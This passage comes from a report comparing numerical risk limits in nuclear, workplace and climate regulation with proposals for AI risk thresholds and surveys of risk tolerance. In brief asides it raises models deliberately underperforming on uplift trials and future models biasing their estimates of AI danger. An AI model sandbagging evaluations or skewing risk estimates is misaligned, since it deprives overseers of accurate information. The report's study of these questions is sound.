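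The goals left other questions open, and the commission never settled some of them. It had proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation, but it had not defined "large". Its staff worked on a definition until 1993. They concluded that, at that frequency, any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and the commission let them stop. Regulators came to rely on measures that are easier to calculate, such as the yearly chance of severe damage to a reactor's core, with a limit of 1 in 10,000. These are measurable substitutes for the harm itself, somewhat like capability thresholds.

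The commission never put a number on "adequate protection" either. In 1990 it decided that a general definition was unnecessary and that it would judge adequacy case by case. The 1986 policy also leaves out contaminated land. The Fukushima accident of 2011 revived debate over that omission, and most of the expert advisers favoured exploring a change, but the commission chose only to update its guidance on costs and benefits.

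Critics have also challenged the estimates that regulators compare with the goals. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, pointed to Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, then recalculated and found it only twice as likely. The group also objected that a backup shutdown system had proved much less reliable in use than estimated. The NRC found in 1990 that a sample of plants appeared to do better than the health goals required, but it considered the estimates too uncertain to make the goals a condition for a licence.

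In 2000 NRC staff wrote that the 1986 policy "was not a regulation", though it influenced later rules on when plants must add safety equipment.

From the start, the goals excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material. The commission saw no basis for measuring those risks and promised only to keep them very low.

### Two limits and a duty between them

Since 1974, British law has required employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". For years, officials mostly treated the size of industrial risks as a matter for experts. That changed with a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a planned nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in his 1986 report that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public and Parliament could respond to them.

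The result was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). HSE invited comments, published all of them, and revised the document in 1992 after a second inquiry examined it. It argues that the final judgement about a risk belongs to the people who bear it, not to experts alone.

HSE distinguishes between *tolerating* a risk and *accepting* it, which the international guide on safety standards treats as synonyms. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and want it reduced further where possible. They accept a risk when they are content to take it more or less as it is. This distinction produces two limits. Regulators refuse an activity if its risk is above the upper limit, and no further precautions are necessary if the risk is below the lower one. Between the limits, the operator must make the risk "as low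 as reasonably practicable", taking account of the activity's benefits and the cost of further reductions.

According to Koessler and colleagues, the upper limit on the yearly risk of death for a member of the public near a British nuclear plant is 1 in 10,000, and the lower limit is 1 in a million. The upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000. HSE supported its approach by comparing industrial risks with familiar ones. The yearly risk of death was about 1 in 1,000 in the most dangerous jobs in industries such as mining, 1 in 10,000 in traffic, and 1 in a million from gas fires and explosions at home. These comparisons show what risks people put up with, which may differ from the risks they would choose. HSE recognised that people demand much lower risks when others impose them, which helps explain why the upper limit for the public is ten times as strict as the one for workers.

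The limits settle the extreme cases but leave a wide range of risks in between. Suppose a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 50,000 chance of death a year, and a £1 million filter would halve it. Over 30 years the filter would prevent 0.3 deaths on average, at about £3.3 million per death prevented. The plant is well within the upper limit with or without the filter, so the two sides must argue over whether the expense is reasonable. Burnup and Smith, two safety consultants, note that HSE's 2001 document defines the limits for individual risk but gives only guidance on accidents that could kill many people.

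HSE was fairly open about the weakness of its estimates. In 1988 it put the chance of plant failures causing an uncontrolled release at about 1 in a million a year, then raised the range to as much as 1 in 100,000 to allow for human error and other factors it could not quantify. By 1992 better methods covered many of those factors. For software that shuts down a reactor, HSE would not accept a claim of fewer than about 1 failure in 10,000 demands, because testing can miss design faults in complex programs. Operators could still use such software as long as a simpler, hard-wired system backed it up.

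HSE still relies on the framework and has not changed its principles, but does not offer it as guidance to companies, whose legal duty is still to do what is reasonably practicable. In 2025, almost forty years after the Sizewell report, HSE was reviewing its guidelines on how inspectors should judge whether companies meet that duty.

### A temperature without a probability

In the United Nations climate convention of 1992, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but did not say how much warming would be dangerous. European ministers backed a limit of 2°C above pre-industrial levels in 1996, and the convention's members adopted it at Cancún in 2010. Researchers informed the figure by describing the damage to expect at each temperature, including droughts, sea level rise and harm to ecosystems, but governments had to decide how much damage was too much.

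Small island states pressed for a limit of 1.5°C because rising seas could make some of them uninhabitable. As a compromise, the 2015 Paris Agreement commits countries to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. There is no agreed figure for "well below". In 2025 the International Court of Justice treated 1.5°C as the primary goal, which strengthened the case for the lower limit but did not specify how much any country must cut its emissions.

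The agreement also gives no probability of staying under the limit. This is the same gap as in the AI companies' definitions of severe harm, and it has large practical consequences because the climate's response to emissions is uncertain. In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated how much carbon dioxide the world could still emit from the start of 2020 and stay below 2°C:

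| Chance of staying below 2°C | Remaining carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,350 billion tonnes |
| 67% | 1,150 billion tonnes |
| 83% | 900 billion tonnes |

The difference between the first and last rows is 450 billion tonnes, or about eleven years of emissions at recent rates. Two governments could both support the 2°C limit and disagree by a decade about when emissions must end. Even the budget in the strictest row leaves a 1 in 6 chance of exceeding the limit.

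The measurement period also causes confusion. The World Meteorological Organization put the average temperature in 2024 at about 1.55°C above pre-industrial levels, but scientists assess the goal over decades, so one hot year does not breach it. No one can refuse a country permission to emit, either. Each government sets its own target, and the committee that oversees compliance can't impose penalties.

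### What AI has and what it lacks

The safety regulators had data on failures. Aviation had accident records and failure rates for thousands of parts, and FAA guidance from 1988 traces the numerical criteria to historical data on accidents and hazardous incidents. Nuclear power had very few serious accidents, so its analysts built estimates from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other components. The results could be unstable, as they were for the Tennessee plants. Frontier AI is further behind, and Koessler and colleagues consider its risk estimates still highly unreliable, so they think risk thresholds should inform companies' decisions but not determine them. California's incident reports may help, but calculating a failure rate also requires a count of how often people used the models.

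Some AI risks resemble the parts of older fields where regulators avoided numbers. An attacker who uses a model to build a weapon resembles a saboteur more than a mechanical fault, and the NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals. A model that escapes control would be a failure in software far more complex than the reactor programs for which HSE capped reliability claims. These differences weaken the analogy with a part that breaks once in 100,000 hours, though numerical limits for AI could still be set.

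A standard unit of exposure, such as the flight hour, is easier to create because it requires agreement more than evidence. AI companies have not yet agreed on a period over which to measure a model's risk.

AI now partly meets the third condition, a regulator that can refuse approval. The FAA can decline to certify an aircraft, and HSE can stop dangerous work or withhold consent for some high-risk activities. The European Commission recently gained a similar power over AI models, but it has no published risk limit to apply.

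The numbers in the three safety fields guide regulators without binding them. The FAA's guide does not have the force of law, the NRC's goals are a policy statement, and HSE's limits inform its own decisions. A company can't gain approval just by calculating a low enough risk, because the regulator can reject the calculation. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds for AI could tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. That danger is greatest where the company sets the limit, makes the estimate and approves the release.

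They also consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define AI risk thresholds, and call for a discussion of how much risk society is willing to accept. Britain held such a discussion through its nuclear inquiries, and the United States held one through workshops and public comment on a specific figure. The OECD's consultation on AI thresholds did not propose a limit for participants to accept or reject.

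## Proposals for numerical limits on AI risk

Several research groups have proposed ways to set numerical risk limits for AI, as regulators did for aircraft and reactors. Most propose a method and leave others to choose the figure, but one group has calculated a dollar amount. All of the proposals are research papers, and no company or regulator has to follow them.

### From a risk limit to a capability limit

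In 2024, Koessler and colleagues made the most cautious proposal. A company or regulator would choose a risk threshold, model how the harm could occur to find the matching capability threshold, and then rely mainly on capability tests.

The risk threshold would not be binding, because risk estimates are unreliable. A company might find that one of its capability thresholds allows more risk than the risk threshold does, and still keep that capability threshold because the capability is very beneficial or the estimate looks wrong. Exceeding the risk threshold might only require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

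This flexibility is also the proposal's weak point, because there is nearly always a good reason to doubt an estimate of AI risk, and so a company could nearly always justify setting the limit aside. Even so, a limit chosen in advance is harder to relax to suit a finished model.

The paper doesn't recommend a figure. Regulators in other fields have mostly copied limits from one another, but the result varies widely depending on whom they copy. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Maritime regulators tried weighing risks against benefits. They calculated aviation's benefit for each death it risks, using airlines' revenue to measure benefit, and applied that ratio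 to shipping. This method would suit AI poorly, because much of AI's benefit, such as scientific advances, may never appear in a company's revenue.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter link between risk and capability. The developer starts with a risk tolerance, such as less than an X% chance of $Y million in damage a year, and derives two limits from it: a score on a test of dangerous capability, and the measured strength that safeguards must have if the model reaches that score. Fixing any two of the three quantities (the tolerance, the capability and the strength of the safeguards) determines the third. If the safeguards can't reach the required strength, development must stop until they can.

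In one fictional example, if a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the developer must protect it at a specified security level to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. That security level mostly guards against theft, so a real rule would also need a safeguard against customers who misuse the model.

The weak point is the link between the test score and the damage, which Campos and colleagues acknowledge remains hard to establish. They suggest asking experts, for instance, which hacking task a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large American company by 10 percentage points. Tests also go out of date. By July 2026 the best models solved about 93% of Cybench, so Anterola and colleagues rejected it as an indicator. A limit of 60% would have served as a warning only once, when models first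 passed it.

When severity is hard to quantify, Campos and colleagues would accept a described scenario with a numerical probability. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. At exactly 10% a year, the chance of at least one such event in ten years would be about 65%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* likewise recommends that companies either quantify severity or describe a scenario with a numerical probability.

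They also describe the tolerance as a budget that a developer can "spend" on different abilities, with more for coding, for example, if that is its priority. But they define the tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. If each developer used the whole budget, the combined risk would be far higher than that.

### A network of causes

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have concentrated on turning worded thresholds into probabilities. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) gave companies and governments principles, case studies and recommended thresholds. They thought capability tests were not enough on their own and wanted thresholds to account for a range of threats and their possible harms. In the group's revision a year later, one cyber threshold concerns models that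 change attackers' methods so much that they outpace defences or cause a "rapid or dramatic shift" in the threat. A weakness of this threshold is that someone still has to judge which shifts are dramatic.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, concede that this wording keeps some of the vagueness they criticise in companies' thresholds. To address this, they propose a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each effect has a probability that depends on its causes. The network uses test results, crime statistics and expert opinion to estimate the probability that the world is in a state labelled, for example, "intolerable".

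A network with one cause and one effect, using invented numbers, shows how this works. Suppose there is a 60% chance that criminals have a model that writes phishing messages as well as an expert does. If they have one, the chance that successful phishing doubles within a year is 40%, and if they don't, it is 10%. The overall chance of doubling is then:

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28

If a new test raises the probability that criminals have such a model from 60% to 90%, the chance that phishing doubles rises from 28% to 37%. The network can also be used to infer causes from effects. If phishing does double, the probability that criminals had such a model rises from the original 60% to 86% (0.24 ÷ 0.28).

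For their case study of phishing, Jackson and colleagues collected real figures that could inform such a network. In one experiment, a fully automated system persuaded 54% of its targets to click a link. Human experts did about as well, while the click rate for ordinary phishing was 12%. The number of phishing attacks an industry group observed per quarter roughly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, though AI isn't the only possible cause.

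Larger networks need a lot of information. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes requires a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. Much of the evidence is also poor, and security companies may exaggerate threats that their products address. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which Jackson and colleagues wrote after a workshop with 22 experts, points out that standard networks can't contain loops, such as attackers adapting to defenders who are adapting to them. Even a perfect network would only estimate the risk. The Berkeley researchers call the choice of what is intolerable a societal problem, not a statistical one, and they don't propose a number.

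### A dollar figure for cyber risk

The fullest calculation is in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the July 2026 paper by Anterola and colleagues. They want a floor, a minimum standard that every company would meet and any company could exceed. For each kind of cyberattack, they calculate:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

The harm that AI adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. They then scale the result by how widely the company releases the model:

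added harm under a given release = exposure × added harm at full public access

Exposure is 1 when anyone can use the model through the company's servers. It is 2 when anyone can download the model's weights, because users can then remove the safeguards. It is below 1 for restricted releases.

Their main example is Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model. These are the figures for one of the ten kinds of attack, ransomware against large companies:

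| | Without AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Probability of success | 50% | 60% |
| Harm per success | $4 million | $4 million |
| Expected harm per year | $100 billion | $12 billion |

The 60% comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 trials. Over all ten kinds of attack, the added harm at full public access is $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues compare this with a limit of $1 billion:

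$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5%

To stay within the limit, a company would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have under an open public release. That doesn't mean admitting 1.5% of customers, because effective access also depends on how much of the model's ability the safeguards leave intact, how fast attackers can work, how often monitoring misses them, and how much leaks out through theft or insiders.

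| Release | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion |

On these figures, vetting customers reduces the harm far more than filtering their requests does. But Anterola and colleagues are confident only about internal use, because the result for vetted customers depends on how well the vetting works, and they have no measurements of that.

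### What the dollar figure depends on

Anterola and colleagues mostly assumed the inputs themselves. They chose the attempts, success rates and losses for the ten kinds of attack to match an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also chose the exposure values, for which they cite no source. The results are proportional to the cybercrime estimate, so the permitted exposure could be anywhere from 0.7% to 7.4% even if every other assumption is right. They call the figures illustrative and make a strong claim only about full public access, for which losses exceed $1 billion at both ends of the estimate's range.

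The comparison with $1 billion is also inexact. California's SB 53 applies that figure to the damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total. Nearly three quarters of that total comes from phishing, common malware, email fraud and ransomware against small firms, where no single crime causes close to $1 billion in damage. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and treat $1 billion as a rough reference point, so their result doesn't show that the model would cause a catastrophe as California defines it. As a limit on a yearly total, $1 billion is strict, at only 0.2% of the assumed cost of cybercrime. But it is much looser than the example from Campos and colleagues, a 1% chance of losing $500 million, which has an expected cost of $5 million.

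More seriously, the total depends little on the ability that prompted the calculation, because most of it comes from the assumption that AI increases ordinary fraud. For a model that never completes the simulated attack, the added harm is still $49.9 billion, and the permitted exposure rises only to 2%. A $1 billion limit would therefore have ruled out public access to models that failed the test every time.

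This also explains why a large disagreement in the inputs changes the total only modestly. When Anterola and colleagues multiply estimates for each stage of an attack on a large company, they get a success rate of 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% from the simulation. They do not resolve this discrepancy. Replacing 60% with 8.4% would lower the total to about $52 billion.

The estimate could be too low, because it applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts. If the 50,000 existing ransomware attempts also began to succeed 60% of the time, the yearly harm from this kind of attack would rise by $32 billion instead of $12 billion. The estimate could also be too high, because it leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders. If better defences cancelled all the added harm from the simpler attacks, about $18 billion would remain.

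### A test result as the trigger

Under the cyber floor that Anterola and colleagues propose, a model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the entire simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, within a computing budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). The floor doesn't rely on any of the dollar figures above. The four models they list from before April 2026 had comparable or smaller budgets and never succeeded. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 trials and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Both would have triggered the floor in April 2026, although only OpenAI had a cyber threshold of its own.

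The rule is easy to check but less robust than it looks. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that a single lucky run cannot decide the result. With the type of interval they choose, however, one success always puts the lower end above zero. One success in ten trials, for example, puts it at about 0.25%. A dangerous model can also go undetected by chance, since one that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten trials.

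The result also depends on how much computing power the model can use. Models do better with more, and the researchers who built the simulation saw no sign of this levelling off. A company could therefore keep its model under the floor by testing it with little computing power. To prevent this, Anterola and colleagues would fix the computing budget, the software around the model and the number of trials in advance.

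### Why there is no biological limit

The same formula gives no usable answer for biological weapons. Cybercrime provides data, though poor, on attempts, successes and losses. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that experts have to estimate all three terms, and nobody can check the result against experience.

AI also helps with some steps of an attack more than others. A chatbot can help with planning, but some later steps depend on materials, equipment and practical skill. In an invented example, a group has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly and a 1% chance of completing everything that follows, for a total of 0.5%. A model that made the planning perfect would double the total, but only to 1%. Anterola and colleagues caution that attackers may have several routes through a difficult step, which makes it less of an obstacle, and that AI tools for biological design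 and laboratory automation may be lowering the practical barriers.

They looked for a test that covered the whole process, that strong models had not already mastered, and that several companies had validated, but found none. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest. Participants' plans scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just below the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. But Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small, Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, and a model that recognises such a trial might deliberately perform below its ability.

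Anterola and colleagues therefore describe only what a limit would look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each step, and a computer would combine their estimates many times to reflect the uncertainty. The limit would apply if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a preset ratio, such as 2, so a 10% chance of that much help would be enough. The help would also have to come at the difficult practical steps, which rules out cases like the perfect planner above. Experts have not yet made the estimates for those steps.

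### A limit on the pace of AI research

Automated AI research can lead to harm in more than one way, so Anterola and colleagues base their floor for it on the speed of progress. The floor applies when a model makes AI progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. They chose it to fit the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They read Anthropic's threshold as progress at twice the normal rate for a year, and OpenAI's as progress at five times the normal rate for three months. Both yield one extra year of progress (1 × 1 = 1 and 4 × ¼ = 1). They used OpenAI's version because only a more advanced model would reach it, which makes the rule less demanding for companies.

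One measure of AI progress is an index that combines many test scores. Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier. That is about 43.6 points a year, which is 2.66 times the earlier trend of about 16.4 but well short of five times. If AI had caused this acceleration and the faster pace had lasted a year, the acceleration would still have met Anthropic's own, stricter test.

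The index can't distinguish an acceleration caused by AI from one caused by the company buying more computers. It also records only gains made before the new model was available to help with research. And a company can change the result by choosing when to release a model. A gain of 21 points in 91 days is 5.1 times the trend and crosses the floor. If the company holds the same model back for two more weeks, the rate falls to 4.5 times the trend and the floor doesn't apply. Anterola and colleagues suggest that outside auditors may need to measure a model's abilities before its release.

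### False precision

A figure such as 1.5% looks more certain than the assumptions behind it. Many participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that more detailed models would help while the data are so poor. Extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy, and small changes in weak assumptions can produce large changes in the result. A model with five uncertain quantities has 10 possible correlations between them, and one with ten has 45, but most current models treat the quantities as independent. No one can test the models against outcomes, because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened.

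Many models may also produce only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover a few chosen scenarios and miss the rest. A company needs an upper bound to show that it is within a limit. With a lower bound, it could appear to meet the limit just by modelling fewer scenarios.

Jackson and colleagues reply that a model can be useful without being accurate. Two models might estimate the yearly damage at $1 billion and $50 billion, yet both predict that vetting customers prevents more harm than filtering their requests. A company could reasonably choose its safeguards on that basis. The reply works less well for thresholds, because a company with a $10 billion limit would still not know whether it had exceeded that limit.

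Because experts are scarce, researchers have tried asking language models to make the estimates instead. This is cheap, and some of the results correlate well with human estimates. But it means AI systems help estimate the danger of AI systems, and future models might have reasons to bias their answers, as people can too. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and asking each of them about only one step of an attack, which would make it harder for anyone to bias the final figure in favor of a release.

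### Risks without a known upper bound

Collman, Rogero and Brewer raise a deeper difficulty in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay in a series published by MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Companies list the dangers they can foresee and guard against each one, but this doesn't give them an estimate of the total risk, which includes dangers that nobody has thought of. Bridge engineers know that even a collapse won't kill a billion people, but frontier developers have no such limit on the harm they could cause, and some of them talk about human extinction.

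Any limit on expected harm is hard to apply to the risk of human extinction, because the estimate depends on very small probabilities that no test can currently tell apart. A 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people has an expected harm of 80,000 deaths, while a 1 in 10 million chance has one of 800. The choice between those two probabilities could affect the total more than everything else in the calculation.

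Collman and colleagues still consider numbers useful here. They want developers to publish an estimate of the total risk, including the unknown part, "even if that number is itself a guess", and to revise it as they learn more. In their view, a company could justify leaving a danger such as extremely persuasive AI out of its framework by arguing that the risk is below some stated percentage, but not by saying that it doesn't yet understand the danger. They expect that honest estimates would show continued development to be reckless, and they suspect that this is why companies avoid publishing numbers.

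A published guess would give critics a specific number to challenge. But it would be a weak basis for a legal limit, because a regulator could not show that a company's guess of 1 in 10 million was wrong.

### The tolerance implied by a release

The most general reply to all these objections is that a company chooses how much risk to accept even if it declines to state a number. A company that releases a model already accepts some risk, and Koessler and colleagues point out that it also makes an implicit judgement about the value of the lives at stake. Campos and colleagues add that a developer implicitly sets its risk tolerance when it chooses its safeguards, but that most outsiders can't tell what that tolerance is.

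A release without a numerical limit also puts a price on human life, which is a good answer to anyone who objects to limits on that ground. But this argument doesn't solve the problem of measurement. Suppose one company believes that its model carries a 1 in a million risk of catastrophe and would accept 1 in 100,000, while another believes that its model carries a 1 in 1,000 risk and would accept 1 in 500. Both release their models, and outsiders see the same decision. A release shows only that the company's tolerance was at least as high as its own estimate of the risk, if it made one, so outsiders would need to know both the estimate and the tolerance to learn more.

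The argument also doesn't establish whose tolerance should count. Like Koessler and colleagues, Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the limit, and they add that the process should be democratically legitimate. Until regulators set one, they want each developer to publish its own tolerance, consult the public about it, and justify any large departure from the limits in other industries.

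## Asking people how much AI risk they would accept

Anyone who wants the public to help set a limit has to find out how much risk people would accept. Pollsters have mostly asked how likely people think a catastrophe is, and those estimates don't show where people would set the limit. Of two people who both put the risk at 10%, one might want development to stop at 1%, while the other might accept even 20% in exchange for curing most diseases.

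Researchers often ask people to estimate AI risk but hardly ever ask how much of it they would accept. ORI's *The End of the World*, an American research project that began in May 2025, describes itself as the first systematic study of public views on human extinction and calls the earlier literature "scanty".

### What the public has been asked

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) came closest to asking people for a limit. Its five studies included 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, but participants thought the chance would have to be around 30% before preventing extinction became society's highest priority.

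The 30% figure reflects how participants ranked extinction from any cause against other problems, not how much risk they would accept. Someone could want a dangerous project stopped at a 1% risk of extinction and still rank healthcare above preventing extinction. Participants also wanted society to spend far more on prevention at the level of risk they thought already existed, so they would probably start refusing risks well below 30%.

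Public First asked 2,064 American adults about AI directly in a poll for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, as SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports. Of those surveyed, 17% thought advanced AI was almost certain to destroy humanity someday, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Another 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none, according to *民調：大多數美國人認為人工智能毀滅人類的風險真實存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. While 48% wanted to pause development, 31% wanted to continue. The poll also found that 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries if it made AI safer, and 37% would take the risk in order to lead.

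The trade-off question measures tolerance, but not as a number, because a person who would take the risk might believe it to be 0.1% or 40%. Responses also depend on the options offered. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that same month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which may reflect different answer options more than a difference in the people surveyed.

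In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), participants used a slider from 0% to 100% to say how likely AI was to cause human extinction in "the next decade or two". They then chose whether to accelerate AI progress, maintain its pace, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. They were not asked what probability of extinction would change their choice, the one further question needed to measure their risk limit.

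### What experts' estimates can reveal

The largest recent expert exercise is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm in the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

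The experts estimated that if companies and governments carried on as before, 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The figure for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). With "pragmatic mitigations", five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

Saeri and colleagues use the 10% line only as a reference level for comparing the risks, not as a limit on what is acceptable. An expert who answered 21.5% might find that figure horrifying or worth bearing. The estimates can inform a decision once someone else sets the limit. A government willing to accept a 10% chance for each risk could accept 19 of the 24 after mitigation, while one willing to accept only 5% could accept none of them.

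Even then, it would need to know which catastrophe the experts had in mind. Equating a million deaths with $100 billion implies $100,000 per death, compared with $20 million per casualty in California's law. An expert could therefore reach the top level of harm by imagining a very expensive cyberattack that kills nobody. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the measures of harm may not be equivalent.

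*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that asked for something closer to a preference. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 responses. One question was "Which best describes your position on when we should build AGI?" The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The options were never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible. There was little consensus between professional groups or within them.

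These answers don't by themselves reveal how much risk the experts would tolerate, because those who wanted AGI soon also tended to think it safe. Their agreement with the statement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.8 among those who would never build AGI. Everyone in the survey could have had the same tolerance and still disagreed about timing. To detect a difference in tolerance, a researcher would have to compare people who give the same estimate of the risk but disagree about when or whether to build AGI.

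About 43% of the experts agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic AI risks, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, so some experts think researchers should be concerned about risks that people generally overstate. This is weak evidence because the sample was small. Only about ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship.

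### Limits that people have stated

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed the strictest figure. He told PC Gamer that humanity would accept a risk of extinction closer to 1 in 100 million a year. According to *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown is acceptable, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

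Both steps are open to question. American regulators use a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for severe damage to a reactor's core, so Russell's starting point is a thousand times stricter than theirs. His second step is lenient, since extinction is far more than a hundred times as bad as a meltdown. Even a risk of 1 in 100 million a year means 80 expected deaths a year. Russell also calculates that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which corresponds to a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000. That is lower than several executives' estimates of 10% to 25%, unless those cover a century or more.

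Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, told Fortune (2025) that even a 1% chance of extinction, or of destroying democracies, is "not acceptable". He has not said how far below 1% his limit is, so he may well agree with Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was working at OpenAI at the time, is unusual in having published both the risk he would accept and the risk he expects. He had written that his "Faust parameter", the chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, might be as high as 2%. Some readers took this for his estimate of the actual risk. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson pointed out that he had never said so, then estimated a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction.

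Executives and company researchers have mostly estimated the risk without saying how much they would accept. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI* reports estimates from three company leaders, and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports one from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. These estimates are for different outcomes, ranging from catastrophic harm to the death of everyone.

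| Person | Stated limit | Estimate | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | About 1 in 100 million a year | At least 100,000 times the limit | Wants governments to intervene |
| Yoshua Bengio | Below 1% | In the same range as the executives', according to Russell | Develops "non-agentic" AI intended to make other systems safer |
| Scott Aaronson | Perhaps 2% | About 2% | Favoured proceeding "with extreme caution" |
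| Dario Amodei | No number | 25% | Runs Anthropic and wants slower progress |
| Sundar Pichai | No number | 10% | Runs Google |
| Elon Musk | No number | 20% | Leads xAI |
| Evan Hubinger | No number | More than 10% within a decade | Works on alignment at Anthropic |

Nobody in the table clearly continues work that he rates as more dangerous than his own stated limit. Aaronson comes closest, with an estimate about equal to his limit. He proceeded because AI seemed at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. Among the people building frontier models, those with the highest risk estimates have not said what figure would make them stop.

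Officials have said even less about how much AI risk they would accept, and anyone who considers the risk imaginary has no need to set a limit. When asked in September whether extinction concerned him, President Trump said it did not and that he worried about failing to "win AI", according to SmarterArticles.

### Why people continue

Amodei has explained his position at the greatest length. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that developers are rolling "cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI and how well governments oversee it, and that good choices can make the risk very small.

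This is a fair objection to treating a single risk estimate as fixed. But even after making all those careful choices, a company still needs a limit to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but "safely", like "acceptable", doesn't specify how much risk is allowed.

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, who gave his estimate the next day, wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and he stayed at the company. The two researchers may tolerate different amounts of risk, or they may disagree about whether a safety researcher reduces the risk by staying.

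Russell offers another explanation for the executives' conduct. Fortune (2026) reported that he believes they each want to "disarm" but can't do so alone, because competitors would take their company's place and investors would remove them. If he is right, their conduct mainly shows how little choice they think they have.

### Reading limits from behaviour

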